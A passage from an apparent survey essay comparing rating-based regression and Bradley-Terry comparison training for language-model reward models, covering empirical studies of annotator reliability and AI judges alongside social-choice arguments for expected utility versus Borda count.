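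This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the fixed length puts everyone's preferences on a common scale. Suppose 80% of students are high-income, with weights of about (−0.1, 0.995) on grant information and clarity, and the other 20% are low-income, with weights of about (0.995, 0.1). When two answers differ only in grant information, 80% of students choose the one with less. But when the answer with more grant information is also less clear, low-income students often still choose it, which shows how much the information matters to them. The average weight on grant information is 0.8 × (−0.1) + 0.2 × 0.995 = 0.12, so including it raises average utility. The method still couldn't detect that one group cared more about both features than the other.

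One comparison per person can't show how much people disagree. If half the population has weights $\theta$ and the other half has $-\theta$, every comparison is evenly split, whatever $\theta$ is. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights. Asking each person one graded question, whether one answer is better than another by at least a given threshold, is also enough for almost every threshold. Halpern and colleagues report a similar result for asking people to pick the best of three answers, again under structural assumptions.

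With the whole distribution, a developer could also penalise inequality or choose a set of answers that serves different groups. But the proofs require answers that differ in every possible direction, which is hard to achieve with real text.

### Willingness to pay

Instead of inferring how strongly people feel, a developer can ask. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another. If $w$ is the amount for replacing $b$ with $a$, training minimises the average of

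$$\big(v(a)-v(b)-w\big)^2.$$

This is the least-squares fit to graded comparisons from the third section, so with enough data the scores follow the average amount people would pay. Whitfill and Slocum chose money because five dollars is worth five times as much as one, whereas a rating of 5 on a 1-to-5 scale doesn't mean five times as much as a rating of 1.

They are mainly concerned with trade-offs between prompts. A model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt may have slightly worse style on two others. Comparisons record this as one win and two losses, although the correction may matter far more. In one DPO run, 27% of the prompts they tracked ended with a higher loss than they started with, so training does improve some prompts at the expense of others.

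Five annotators supplied more than 25,000 judgements and reported that stating a dollar amount made each judgement take about 6–10% longer. On held-out data, a model trained on the amounts had a squared error 55.92% lower than one trained only on which answer people preferred. Some of that reduction could come from scale alone, because Bradley-Terry scores aren't calibrated to dollars.

A more direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that annotators could say which whole model they preferred. Training on the amounts picked the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for DPO, and was right in 92% of the cases where the two methods disagreed. In ordinary chatbot training, the two methods favoured the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting each case by its stated value widened the gap (56.7% and 52.8%). DPO did better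 on matters of style.

These results don't show that willingness to pay recovers a population's average utility. Whitfill and Slocum say they are modelling a single developer's preferences, not combining those of many people. They assume that another dollar is always worth the same to that developer. It is hard to defend assuming that a dollar is worth the same to different people. If a dollar is worth one unit of utility to high-income students and four units to low-income students, low-income students would pay only $2.50 for information worth 10 units to them. The average willingness to pay for explaining the grant is then 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2.5 = −0.3, so explaining the grant ranks below leaving it out.

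They also divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation. This doesn't distort any one person's preferences, but it removes differences between people in how much they care, as standardising ratings does. The amounts are also hypothetical, because nobody had to pay.

### Response times

People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. The usual explanation is the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold $B$ for one option or $-B$ for the other. The evidence drifts at a rate $D$, the difference in utility. With noise of unit variance, the chance of choosing $a$ and the average time $T$ are

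$$\Pr(a)=\sigma(2BD),\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{B}{D}\tanh(BD).$$

Without the times, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. With $B=1$, a person with $D=3$ chooses $a$ in 99.8% of comparisons and takes 0.33 time units on average. At $D=10$, the choice is only slightly more predictable, but the average time falls to 0.10. Times can therefore still help measure the strength of a preference when the choice is almost certain.

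Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that this is enough to estimate the average of $D$ from one anonymous choice per person. Their estimator is

$$\frac1n\sum_i y_i\,w_B(t_i),$$

where $y_i$ is +1 for choosing $a$ and −1 for choosing $b$, and $w_B(t_i)$ is a weight based on the time taken. For very fast answers the weight is close to $B/t_i$, the speed needed to cover the distance $B$ in that time. The weights make each person's expected contribution equal to their own $D$, so the average is unbiased however much people differ. Developers don't know $B$, but the fastest responses in a large sample reveal it.

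The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold. If low-income students thought more carefully before answering, their slower choices would look like weak preferences. Reading time can also make preferences look weak, particularly when the answers are long. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for both problems, but chatbot datasets rarely include response times.

In simulations, their estimate kept improving with more data, while the Bradley-Terry estimate levelled off at the wrong value. They also tested the method on 13,793 real choices that 98 people made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The target was the average of the preferences fitted to each person separately. Using response times raised the pooled estimate's cosine similarity to this target from 0.993–0.994 to about 0.998. Both estimates were very close to the target, so this shows that the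 method can work on real timings but not that it makes much practical difference.

Other work on response times has a different aim. *Preference Learning with Response Time* uses a similar diffusion model but assumes that all annotators share one reward function, so its guarantees don't cover hidden disagreement. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) doesn't use the diffusion model. It sorts comparisons from fastest to slowest, usually within one annotator's work, and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger score gaps. In simulations, it needed only 61–83% as much data to match Bradley-Terry.

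The method did poorly with the real response times in MultiPref. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotators' other tasks, such as writing justifications, may have obscured the time they spent choosing. When the method used the annotators' stated strength of preference, "slight" or "clear", instead of response time, it scored only 0.6 points higher than Bradley-Terry on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, which was not a statistically significant difference. When it used agreement among the four annotators, it scored 3.0 points higher than Bradley-Terry.

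Agreement helps predict which answer people will prefer, but it doesn't measure how much they care. In the grant example, 80% of students agree on leaving the grant out, so treating agreement as strength of preference would reinforce the majority's choice. Sorting response times within each annotator's work can show which of a person's preferences are strongest, but it discards the differences between people that are needed to calculate expected utility.

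### Giving the model the missing context

A developer who knows the hidden context can give it to the reward model along with the answer. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tests how much this helps, using more than 20,000 examples written by GPT-4 Turbo. The examples come in pairs, so that the better answer to a prompt under one context is the worse answer under another. In a small check, human judges agreed with at least 95% of the labels.

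Without the context, no model can do better than chance on these examples. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 51%. It scored 87% when given a short statement of what mattered in the answer, and 75% when given a description of the user's situation. After further training on such examples, it scored 98.5% with the statement and 96.2% with the description.

The gains were much smaller on ordinary data, where most prompts imply what a good answer looks like. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the original reward model's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 79.3% when GPT-4 supplied a plausible context. The specially trained model reached 90.9% when GPT-4 was given the user's choice before writing the context, but a developer wouldn't have that choice in advance.

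Reward models can also fail to use the context they are given. When the original reward model was told to rate bad answers higher, it still agreed with users' normal preferences 65% of the time on the Arena data. Special training reduced this to 52%, but a model that followed the instruction would have scored well below 50%. These models are from 2024, so the exact figures are probably out of date.

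Pitis and colleagues argue that explicit context is better than a distribution over hidden contexts, because a wide distribution doesn't show which answer suits a particular user. Explicit context also lets the developer choose how to combine the contexts. If $v(a,z)$ is the score of answer $a$ in context $z$, averaging it over the population estimates expected utility, but only if the scores measure strength of preference in the same units in every context. If each group's choice never varies, comparisons can show that the groups disagree but not which one cares more.

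If both groups have logistic noise of the same size, knowing the context is enough to recover the average. In the example of the offensive answer, the 90% who slightly prefer $b$ choose it 62% of the time, which implies a difference of 0.5. For $a$ to rank first, the other 10% must prefer $a$ by more than 4.5, so they must choose $b$ less than about once in 91 comparisons. The developer can check this without measuring the 10% group's full preference of 10.5, which would take far more data.

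A chatbot that knows the context when it answers may not need an average. It could explain the grant to students who need it and leave it out for the rest. Pitis and colleagues tested whether a model could infer such a context from a user's earlier choices. They used five invented users, whose preferences GPT-4 Turbo supplied. Accuracy was 53% with no profile, 64% with a profile inferred from two choices, 76% with one inferred from 32, and 80% with the true profile.

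## What happens when both methods are trained on the same items?

Developers usually train regression models on one dataset and Bradley-Terry models on another, so a difference in performance could come from the method or the data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) removed most of this ambiguity by releasing preferences for the same prompts and answers already rated in HelpSteer2. They describe their test as the first comparison of the two methods on adequately matched data.

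The same annotators rated both answers on HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scales, for helpfulness and four other qualities, and then compared them. They could call either answer slightly better, better or much better, or say that neither was valid, but they couldn't declare a tie. Every reward model started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The test was RewardBench, which has 2,985 prompts, each with one accepted and one rejected answer. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the accepted answer higher.

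| Reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 |
| Regression on all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a required margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Weighted Bradley-Terry, starting from the helpfulness regression | 93.7 |
| The same, with its parameters moved further in the direction of training | 94.1 |

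Regression beat plain Bradley-Terry by 1.5 points, but the two versions of regression differed from each other by 0.6 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the model uses all the information in the annotations, including strength of preference.

The weighted version multiplies the loss on each pair by a strength $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". If a developer trained it on every annotator's label, the best fit for a single pair would be

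$$\sigma\big(v(a)-v(b)\big)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_z[m\,\mathbf{1}\{a\text{ preferred}\}]}{\mathbb{E}_z[m]}.$$

In the grant example, suppose low-income students say including the explanation is much better and high-income students say leaving it out is slightly better. The explanation's weighted win rate is then 0.2 × 3 / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1) = 43%. That is far above the unweighted 20%, but the explanation still loses because the low-income students would need a weight above 4 and the strength scale stops at 3. Wang and colleagues gave each pair one combined label, so in their test the weights couldn't change which answer won and only gave clearer cases more influence on training.

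Across pairs, the difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference. But when two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, since two answers can both deserve a 3 without being equally good. These annotators had just scored both answers when they compared them, so the correlation would probably be lower if different people supplied the ratings and the preferences, or if the same people supplied them on different days.

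The earlier *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found much less agreement. It collected ratings and comparisons independently, and they conflicted on 58% of 500 human comparisons. The conflicts include cases where someone rated two answers equally but preferred one in a direct comparison, so the figure covers many near-ties as well as reversals.

### Forty smaller models

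In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. They trained each one by regression on HelpSteer2 and by plain Bradley-Terry on HelpSteer2-Preference, searching for a good learning rate each time. Regression averaged 75.6 on RewardBench, compared with 62.6 for Bradley-Terry, and scored higher on 37 of the 40 models.

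Hidden context probably doesn't explain the 13-point gap. The gap was widest in RewardBench's Chat category, which pairs an answer from a good model with one from a bad model. People should disagree least about these pairs, yet regression averaged 93% and Bradley-Terry 74%. One Bradley-Terry model, trained from Falcon3-7B-Instruct, got 50.6% of them right, about what guessing would achieve, while regression from the same starting point got 96.6%. At 70 billion parameters, plain Bradley-Terry scored 97.5% on the same category. Many of the smaller Bradley-Terry models seem to have learned very little, and Ahrabian and colleagues report that Bradley-Terry overfitted more and was less stable in training than regression.

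Regression also had more data to learn from. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts with two answers each, and five ratings per answer. HelpSteer2-Preference has 7,118 pairs after exclusions, and plain Bradley-Terry uses only which answer won in each pair. Regression trained for two passes through its data and Bradley-Terry for one. To combine the five predicted ratings into one score, Ahrabian and colleagues chose the weights that best matched the preferences in the validation set, so the regression models also benefited from some comparison data.

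Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that the gap shrinks as the base model gets stronger, which would explain why it nearly disappears at 70 billion parameters. Their own results support this only weakly. The gap was 15.8 points for Gemma-2-9b, their best regression model, but it was widest, at 28.2 points, for Falcon3-10B, the largest model they tested.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also one of the base models in the 40-model study. In that study, regression from this model scored 84.3 and Bradley-Terry 60.9. Zhang and colleagues derived the preferences from the HelpSteer2 ratings, so both methods learned from the same judgements, and tested on held-out pairs from the same dataset. Both methods reached 67–68% accuracy. Bradley-Terry therefore doesn't always score far below regression when the base model is small.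 The training data, training procedure and test all differed between the two studies, so the cause of the larger gap in the 40-model study remains uncertain.

### How reliable is each format?

If people answer more consistently in one format, a model trained on that format has an advantage unrelated to averages or Borda counts. The best recent evidence comes from art criticism. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in both formats, with five experts for each of three categories of painting. The experts rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, rested for two days, and then compared about half of the possible pairs within their category.

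The experts' rankings were more similar when they came from comparisons than when they came from ratings. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all judges give the same ranking and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was still higher for comparisons when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements. Part of the reason is probably that the experts used the rating scale differently. One expert's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, although all of them had seen reference paintings for each level. However, comparisons took about 108 of the 115 hours of expert time, because 50 paintings need only 50 ratings but form 1,225 pairs.

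Agreement between people doesn't measure how much they care, and it depends heavily on which pairs they see. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), two experts comparing long research reports agreed on 71.4% of pairs on average. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), agreement about image captions reached 95%, partly because the captions in many pairs differed greatly in quality. Such figures can't show whether ratings or comparisons are more reliable unless the same people judge the same items both ways.

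**AI judges** raise similar problems, and developers increasingly use them in place of human annotators. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers from 0 to 100 and also compare them directly, on 7,000 matched pairs. The separate scores tied 59.8% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the direct comparisons. Choosing the better answer by score achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over a random choice, compared with 61.2% for direct comparison. When two scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, the direct comparison usually picked that answer. The advantage didn't hold in every stricter test with four answers per prompt.

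Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) were less favourable to comparisons in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* They rewrote answers that AI judges had rejected to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, then asked the judges again. The judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of direct comparisons but reversed their scores in only 9% of cases. When two answers followed the instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85–93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons.

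These findings are compatible. A judge that gives similar answers the same score ignores irrelevant differences in style, but it also misses small differences in quality. A direct comparison picks up both. Which format works better depends on whether the differences between similar answers matter to users.

A judge's verdicts can also depend on the format and vary between runs. In *TrustJudge* (2025), GPT-4o's separate scores on a five-point scale contradicted its own comparisons 27.5% of the time, and a smaller Llama model's did so 39.7%. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models repeat each of 29 comparisons 50 times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that comparison. These models are older or smaller and the answers were deliberately close in quality, so a current judge may well be more consistent. But even perfect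 consistency in one judge wouldn't show that users agree with each other.

### What these benchmarks leave out

The theory predicts that the two methods will produce different rankings when people disagree and some care much more than others. The matched tests contain little such disagreement, because Wang and colleagues removed much of it from the preference data before training. They kept only the three most similar labels for each pair, then dropped the 10% of pairs where those three were more than two points apart and the 22% where the average rounded to zero.

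This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it can remove the labels of the people who matter to the theory. Suppose four high-income students say leaving the grant out is slightly better (−1 each) and one low-income student says the explanation is much better (+3). The average of all five labels is −0.2, which is almost a tie. But the three most similar labels are all −1, so the pair stays in the dataset as a unanimous slight preference for leaving the grant out. With only two high-income students and one low-income student, the labels would be four points apart and the pair would drop out of the dataset.

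The filtering raised weighted Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, from 0.489 to 0.878. Removing labels that disagree is bound to raise agreement, although Wang and colleagues take the final figure as a sign of good reliability. Outliers were also removed from HelpSteer2's published ratings before averaging. The regression model therefore learned the average rating of the remaining raters, which could differ from the population's expected utility.

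The annotation instructions reduced hidden context further. They ranked the criteria, with instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and told annotators to prefer the shorter answer if all else was equal. So annotators with different ideas of what "helpful" means would often have made the same choice. Each prompt also had only two answers, so the reversals that need a third option couldn't occur.

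RewardBench has a similar limitation because it accepts one answer per prompt. Ahrabian and colleagues took 50 of the items that their best models most often got wrong and asked three annotators to judge each. The majority agreed with the accepted answer 98% of the time. This suggests that the benchmark is of good quality, but also that it contains few questions on which people with different needs would want different answers. RewardBench also doesn't measure the size of a score gap, so a model that treats trivial and vital improvements alike can still get full marks.

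Adding divisive items would not fix the test if it still scored models by how often they agreed with individual people. Suppose a benchmark compared each model's choice with the choices of randomly selected students. A model that left the grant out would be marked correct 80% of the time, and one that explained it only 20% of the time, although the explanation has the higher expected utility. Zhang and colleagues restored the disagreements that HelpSteer2 had filtered out, but they measured accuracy against individual annotators' preferences, so their test also rewards siding with the majority. They also found that neither method's score gaps could identify the pairs on which annotators had strongly opposed preferences, with both methods doing slightly worse than chance.

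The evaluation format can change which method appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of several answers from a chatbot. When people compared the chosen answers with those of a reference model, the comparison-trained model raised the chatbot's original win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4 points with the comparison-trained model and 5 with the rating-trained model.

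### An experiment that would test the theory

A direct test needs people whose interests differ by known amounts. Researchers could assign 80% of participants to the high-income role in the grant example and the rest to the low-income role. They would pay each participant a dollar for every unit of utility the assistant's answer has for their role, or charge them if the utility is negative. The reward model would receive the answers but not the roles.

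Every participant would rate all three answers on a scale wide enough for a gain of 10 and a loss of 1, and compare all three pairs. Half the participants would do the comparisons first. The researchers would keep every label, including conflicting ones. They would then train both kinds of reward model from the same base model on many such prompts, and test them against the average payoff on new prompts.

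The most informative step would be to change the amounts at stake without changing anyone's order of preference. In a second version, the low-income role would gain only $3 from the explanation and $1.50 from the link.

| Option | Average payoff, high stakes | Average payoff, low stakes | Borda count, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the grant | $1.20 | −$0.20 | 0.30 |
| One-line link | $0.80 | −$0.10 | 0.50 |
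| Leave it out | $0 | $0 | 0.70 |

If participants report their payoffs accurately and always choose the option that pays them more, the regression model's ranking should reverse between the two versions, while the Bradley-Terry model should rank omitting the grant first in both. With high stakes, about 105 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that the explanation's mean rating is above zero.

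Two additions would help explain the results. Training with each loss function on both win-or-lose and graded comparisons would separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the answer format. A control group in which everyone has the same payoffs would show how much of any gap comes from training problems like those in the 40-model study, because both methods should then learn the same order.

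A surprising result could show that the theory's assumptions about people are wrong, though its mathematics would still hold. If the regression model failed to reverse its ranking while the control models trained well, it would probably be because people compress large stakes when they rate. If the Bradley-Terry scores for the explanation rose with the stakes, people's choices would contain some information about how much they care.

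## Which ranking is more defensible?

An experiment can show which ranking each method produces, but a developer also has to decide which ranking to aim for. Economists and philosophers have proved theorems supporting each ranking. Each theorem assumes something about what we can know about people's utilities, and those assumptions fit some kinds of hidden context better than others.

### The case for expected utility

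The argument starts with one person choosing between gambles. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern assumed that such a person can rank all gambles consistently, that small changes in probability don't cause sudden jumps in the ranking, and that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change their order. They proved that we can then give each outcome a utility such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

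The zero and the unit of this utility are arbitrary, but the relative sizes of differences are not. Suppose a low-income student values leaving out the grant at 0, the link at 6 and the full explanation at 10. That student is indifferent between the link for certain and a 60% chance of the explanation. The economist John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, gives the general test. Someone gains more from replacing $A$ with $A'$ than from replacing $B$ with $B'$ if they prefer an even chance of $A'$ or $B$ to an even chance of $B'$ or $A$, because

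$$u(A')-u(A)>u(B')-u(B)\iff \tfrac12u(A')+\tfrac12u(B)>\tfrac12u(B')+\tfrac12u(A).$$

So comparisons can carry cardinal information if the options are gambles, though annotators are rarely asked about gambles.

Harsanyi extended the argument to many people in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, sets out the three conditions of the theorem:

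- Each person's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking of gambles, from best to worst for everyone together, obeys them too.
- If everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall. If someone also finds it strictly better, it is strictly better overall.

To see what follows, let $U_i(p)$ be person $i$'s expected utility from gamble $p$, and $W(p)$ the gamble's overall value. Two gambles that give everyone the same expected utilities must be equally good overall, so $W$ depends only on the $U_i$. The value of an even mixture of two gambles is also halfway between their separate values, both for each person and overall. Only a weighted sum has this property, so

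$$W(p)=\text{constant}+\sum_i w_i\,U_i(p),$$

and we can take all the weights to be positive. The theorem doesn't fix their sizes. If we double the numbers that describe one person's utility, halving that person's weight gives the same overall ranking. Ranking by average utility therefore needs a further assumption, that we can express everyone's utility in the same unit and should then weight people equally.

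In his second argument for equal weights, Harsanyi asks what someone would choose if they were equally likely to be any member of the population. In the grant example, that person has a 20% chance of gaining 10 from the explanation and an 80% chance of losing 1, so they would want it included. The philosopher John Rawls thought that someone in this position would instead protect the worst-off person. Greaves attributes the disagreement to decision theory, since Harsanyi assumed the standard theory and Rawls did not.

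A simpler argument for averaging doesn't require comparing utilities between people, but it works only if the winners change from one decision to the next. Suppose the assistant makes 100 decisions like the one about the grant, and every student is among the 20% with a lot at stake in about 20 of them. Following the average gives each student about 20 × 10 − 80 × 1 = 120 units, while following the majority gives them nothing. Judging only by their own utility, every student should want the assistant to follow the average. If the same low-income students have the most at stake every time, they gain 1,000 each while everyone else loses 100, so the argument no longer applies.

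### Why only a weighted average is well defined

Shirali and colleagues arrive at weighted averages without using gambles. Suppose a developer knows exactly how often each group of users chooses each option over every other, and everyone chooses according to the same known link function. The developer can then calculate how much each group's utility differs between options, but not the group's overall level of utility, because adding 5 to all of a group's utilities would not change its choices.

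The developer wants to combine the groups' utilities for an option into one score, $f(u_1(a),\dots,u_k(a))$. No data can settle the level of each group's utilities, so the ranking shouldn't depend on it. This rules out judging an option by its worst-off group. Suppose the first group values $a$ at 1 and $b$ at 2, and the second values $a$ at 4 and $b$ at 2. The lowest value is 1 for $a$ and 2 for $b$, so $b$ ranks first. If we add 5 to the first group's utilities, the lowest values become 4 and 2, and $a$ ranks first. The average puts $a$ ahead by half a point in both cases. Multiplying the groups' utilities, as Nash social welfare does, is ruled out for the same reason as using the lowest value.

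For the ranking to stay the same under every such shift, the order of $a$ and $b$ can depend only on the differences $u_i(a)-u_i(b)$. If the set of options is rich enough and $f$ is continuous or always increases with each group's utility, Shirali and colleagues conclude that $f$ must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. Strictly, the argument determines only the ranking and not $f$ itself, because the exponential of a weighted sum would give the same order and so the same top option.

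This result depends heavily on the shared link function, which supplies a common unit by requiring that a given difference in utility produce the same choice probability for everyone. If low-income students were only a third as decisive as high-income students for the same difference in utility, the developer would estimate their gain from the explanation as 3.3 instead of 10, and the average would fall from 1.2 to −0.13. If people chose without error, the data would determine only the order of each group's utilities, and the ranking by a weighted average would no longer be well defined.

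The result doesn't rule out Borda count either. Shirali and colleagues point out that Borda count gives the same ranking for all utilities that fit the data, so it is consistent. The theorem doesn't cover it because an option's Borda count also depends on the utilities of the other options. The theorem therefore supports expected utility only for a developer who already wants to score each option on its own. Shirali and colleagues prefer to weight people equally and think any other weights would need a strong justification, but they accept that policymakers might give disadvantaged people more weight.

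### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The main objection to expected utility is that we can't observe whether one person's gain of 10 is ten times as large as another's loss of 1. In the 1930s, the economist Lionel Robbins argued that such comparisons have no scientific meaning, and many economists agreed.

Harsanyi replies that we make these comparisons all the time. Someone with a spare concert ticket might give it to the friend who would enjoy it most. This requires comparing only the friends' gains, not their overall happiness, and the same is true of averaging. He argues that people's utilities differ because of their upbringing, genes and experience, and that common psychological laws connect these causes to what people enjoy. We know little about those laws, so our comparisons will often be wrong, particularly for people from very different cultures, but that doesn't make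 them meaningless. Harsanyi concedes that we may be unable to judge some cases, such as whether admirers of very obscure abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim.

This reply is more convincing for some chatbot answers than for others. A developer can reasonably judge that learning how to afford college matters more to a poor student than a slightly longer answer matters to a rich student. It is much harder to judge whether one person likes bullet points more strongly than another dislikes them.

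Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that von Neumann-Morgenstern utility may not measure well-being. Suppose everyone is cautious, and the utility that describes their choices between gambles is the square root of their well-being. Option $a$ gives one person a well-being of 100 and another 0, while $b$ gives both 36. Total well-being is higher with $a$ (100 against 72), but total utility is higher with $b$ (12 against 10). Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that words like "well-being" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory supplied one, so the dispute is mostly about what the words mean. Even if Greaves is right, a developer has to choose a measure, because ratings, willingness to pay and choices between gambles can give different numbers for the same person.

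Greaves also lists objections to Harsanyi's conditions, including one from the economist Peter Diamond. If two patients equally need a treatment and there is only one dose, expected utility theory implies that giving it to the first patient outright is as good as tossing a coin to decide. Many people think the coin toss is better because it is fairer.

Finally, averaging gives a lot of power to people with extreme utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If 99% of users gain 1 from an answer and 1% lose 200, the average is −1.01, so the 1% determine the outcome. That is right if the answer would seriously injure them, but much harder to accept if they are fanatics who can't bear to see a view they dislike.

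### The case for Borda count

Borda count avoids this problem because each person contributes only a percentile to an option's score, however they scale their utilities. One person among $N$ can therefore change the gap between two options' Borda counts by less than $2/N$, compared with up to $8/N$ for average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, and any amount on an unlimited scale. A bounded rating scale therefore also limits the influence of extreme raters, but it understates large stakes that are real.

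In 1974, Peyton Young proved that Borda count is the only rule for choosing winners from people's rankings that has four properties:

- **Neutrality.** The rule treats all options alike.
- **Faithfulness.** If there is only one person, their favourite wins.
- **Consistency.** If two separate groups have winners in common, those options are the winners when the groups combine.
- **Cancellation.** If every pair of options splits people evenly, all the options tie.

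Consistency matters to a developer who pools data. If annotators in France and Brazil favour the same answer, it would be odd for a different answer to win when the developer combines their votes. But average ratings are consistent too, so consistency is no reason to prefer Borda count to them. Young's theorem compares Borda count only with other rules that use rankings.

Comparison data also seldom contain complete rankings, and an annotator may even prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$. In *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, Nitzan and Rubinstein prove a similar theorem that allows such cycles. They keep neutrality, consistency and cancellation, but replace faithfulness with a monotonicity condition.

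A more recent defence starts from Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow showed that with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can handle every possible set of preferences, respect unanimous preferences, avoid giving one person all the power and satisfy "independence of irrelevant alternatives". The last condition means the overall order of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how each person orders $x$ and $y$. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that this condition is too strict because it rules out using evidence about how strongly people feel. In the following example, each person gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to their second and 1 to their third. Ranking options by total points gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

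| | Ranking of 45% of people | Ranking of 55% of people | Points per 100 people for $x$, $y$, $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | $x, z, y$ | $y, x, z$ | 245, 210, 145 |
| Case 2 | $x, y, z$ | $y, x, z$ | 245, 255, 100 |

Nobody changes their mind about $x$ and $y$, but $x$ wins in Case 1 and $y$ wins in Case 2. Arrow's condition forbids this. Maskin thinks the change in winner is reasonable, because the smaller group places $z$ between $x$ and $y$ in Case 1, which suggests that the group sees a bigger gap between $x$ and $y$ in that case.

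The reasoning assumes that an outsider has no prior information that distinguishes the three options. Suppose someone's three utilities are $r>t>s$, and every way of assigning them to the options is equally likely. If the person ranks $x$ first and $y$ last, the gap between them is $r-s$. If they rank $x$ first and $y$ second, it is $r-t$. So the expected gap is larger when the third option, $z$, comes between them. Maskin therefore allows the overall order of two options to depend on how many others each person ranks between them, as well as on how each person orders the two.

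This weaker condition still rules out plurality voting, which counts only first choices, and runoff voting. In an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump wins under plurality, although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters moved him to last place, Kasich would win, even though no one would have changed the order of Kasich and Trump or put anyone new between them.

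Maskin proves that Borda count is the only continuous rule that satisfies his modified independence condition, works for every set of preferences, treats all people alike and all options alike, responds when an option gains support, and is consistent in a weaker sense than Young's. His proof assumes infinitely many voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite groups by requiring that small changes in people's preferences don't affect the outcome too much. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs rules for three options that satisfy modified independence but are far from Borda count. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) shows that with four or more options, Borda count is the only rule that satisfies modified independence, treats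 all people alike and all options alike, and respects unanimous preferences.

On Maskin's argument, Borda count looks like an estimate of expected utility for someone who has only rankings. This is exactly right when each person's utilities for $n$ options are independent draws from a uniform distribution with the same range for everyone. Two options $k$ places apart in a person's ranking then differ in utility by an average of $k/(n+1)$ of that range, so adding up places gives the best available estimate of the difference in total utility.

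But this works only if everyone has the same range, so Borda count doesn't avoid comparing people. Maskin notes that one person who ranks $x$ two places above $y$ exactly cancels out two people who rank $y$ one place above $x$. This exchange rate isn't stated in any of the axioms, but it follows from all of them together. In the grant example, Borda count gives a low-income student's gain of 10 the same weight as a high-income student's loss of 1.

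### Objections to Borda count

In Case 1, $y$ is the first choice of 55% of people and beats both other options by majority vote, but $x$ wins the Borda count. Followers of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century critic of Borda, think that an option that beats every other should always win. Whether $x$ is the better choice depends on information that the rankings don't contain. Suppose everyone values their favourite at 1 and their last choice at 0, and the 55% who prefer $y$ value $x$ at $s$. The average utility is $0.45+0.55s$ for $x$ and 0.55 for $y$, so $x$ is better if $s$ is above about 0.18. Supporters of expected utility can't use Condorcet's principle against Borda count, because their own ranking violates it too. Leaving out the grant beats both alternatives by majority vote but has the lowest average utility.

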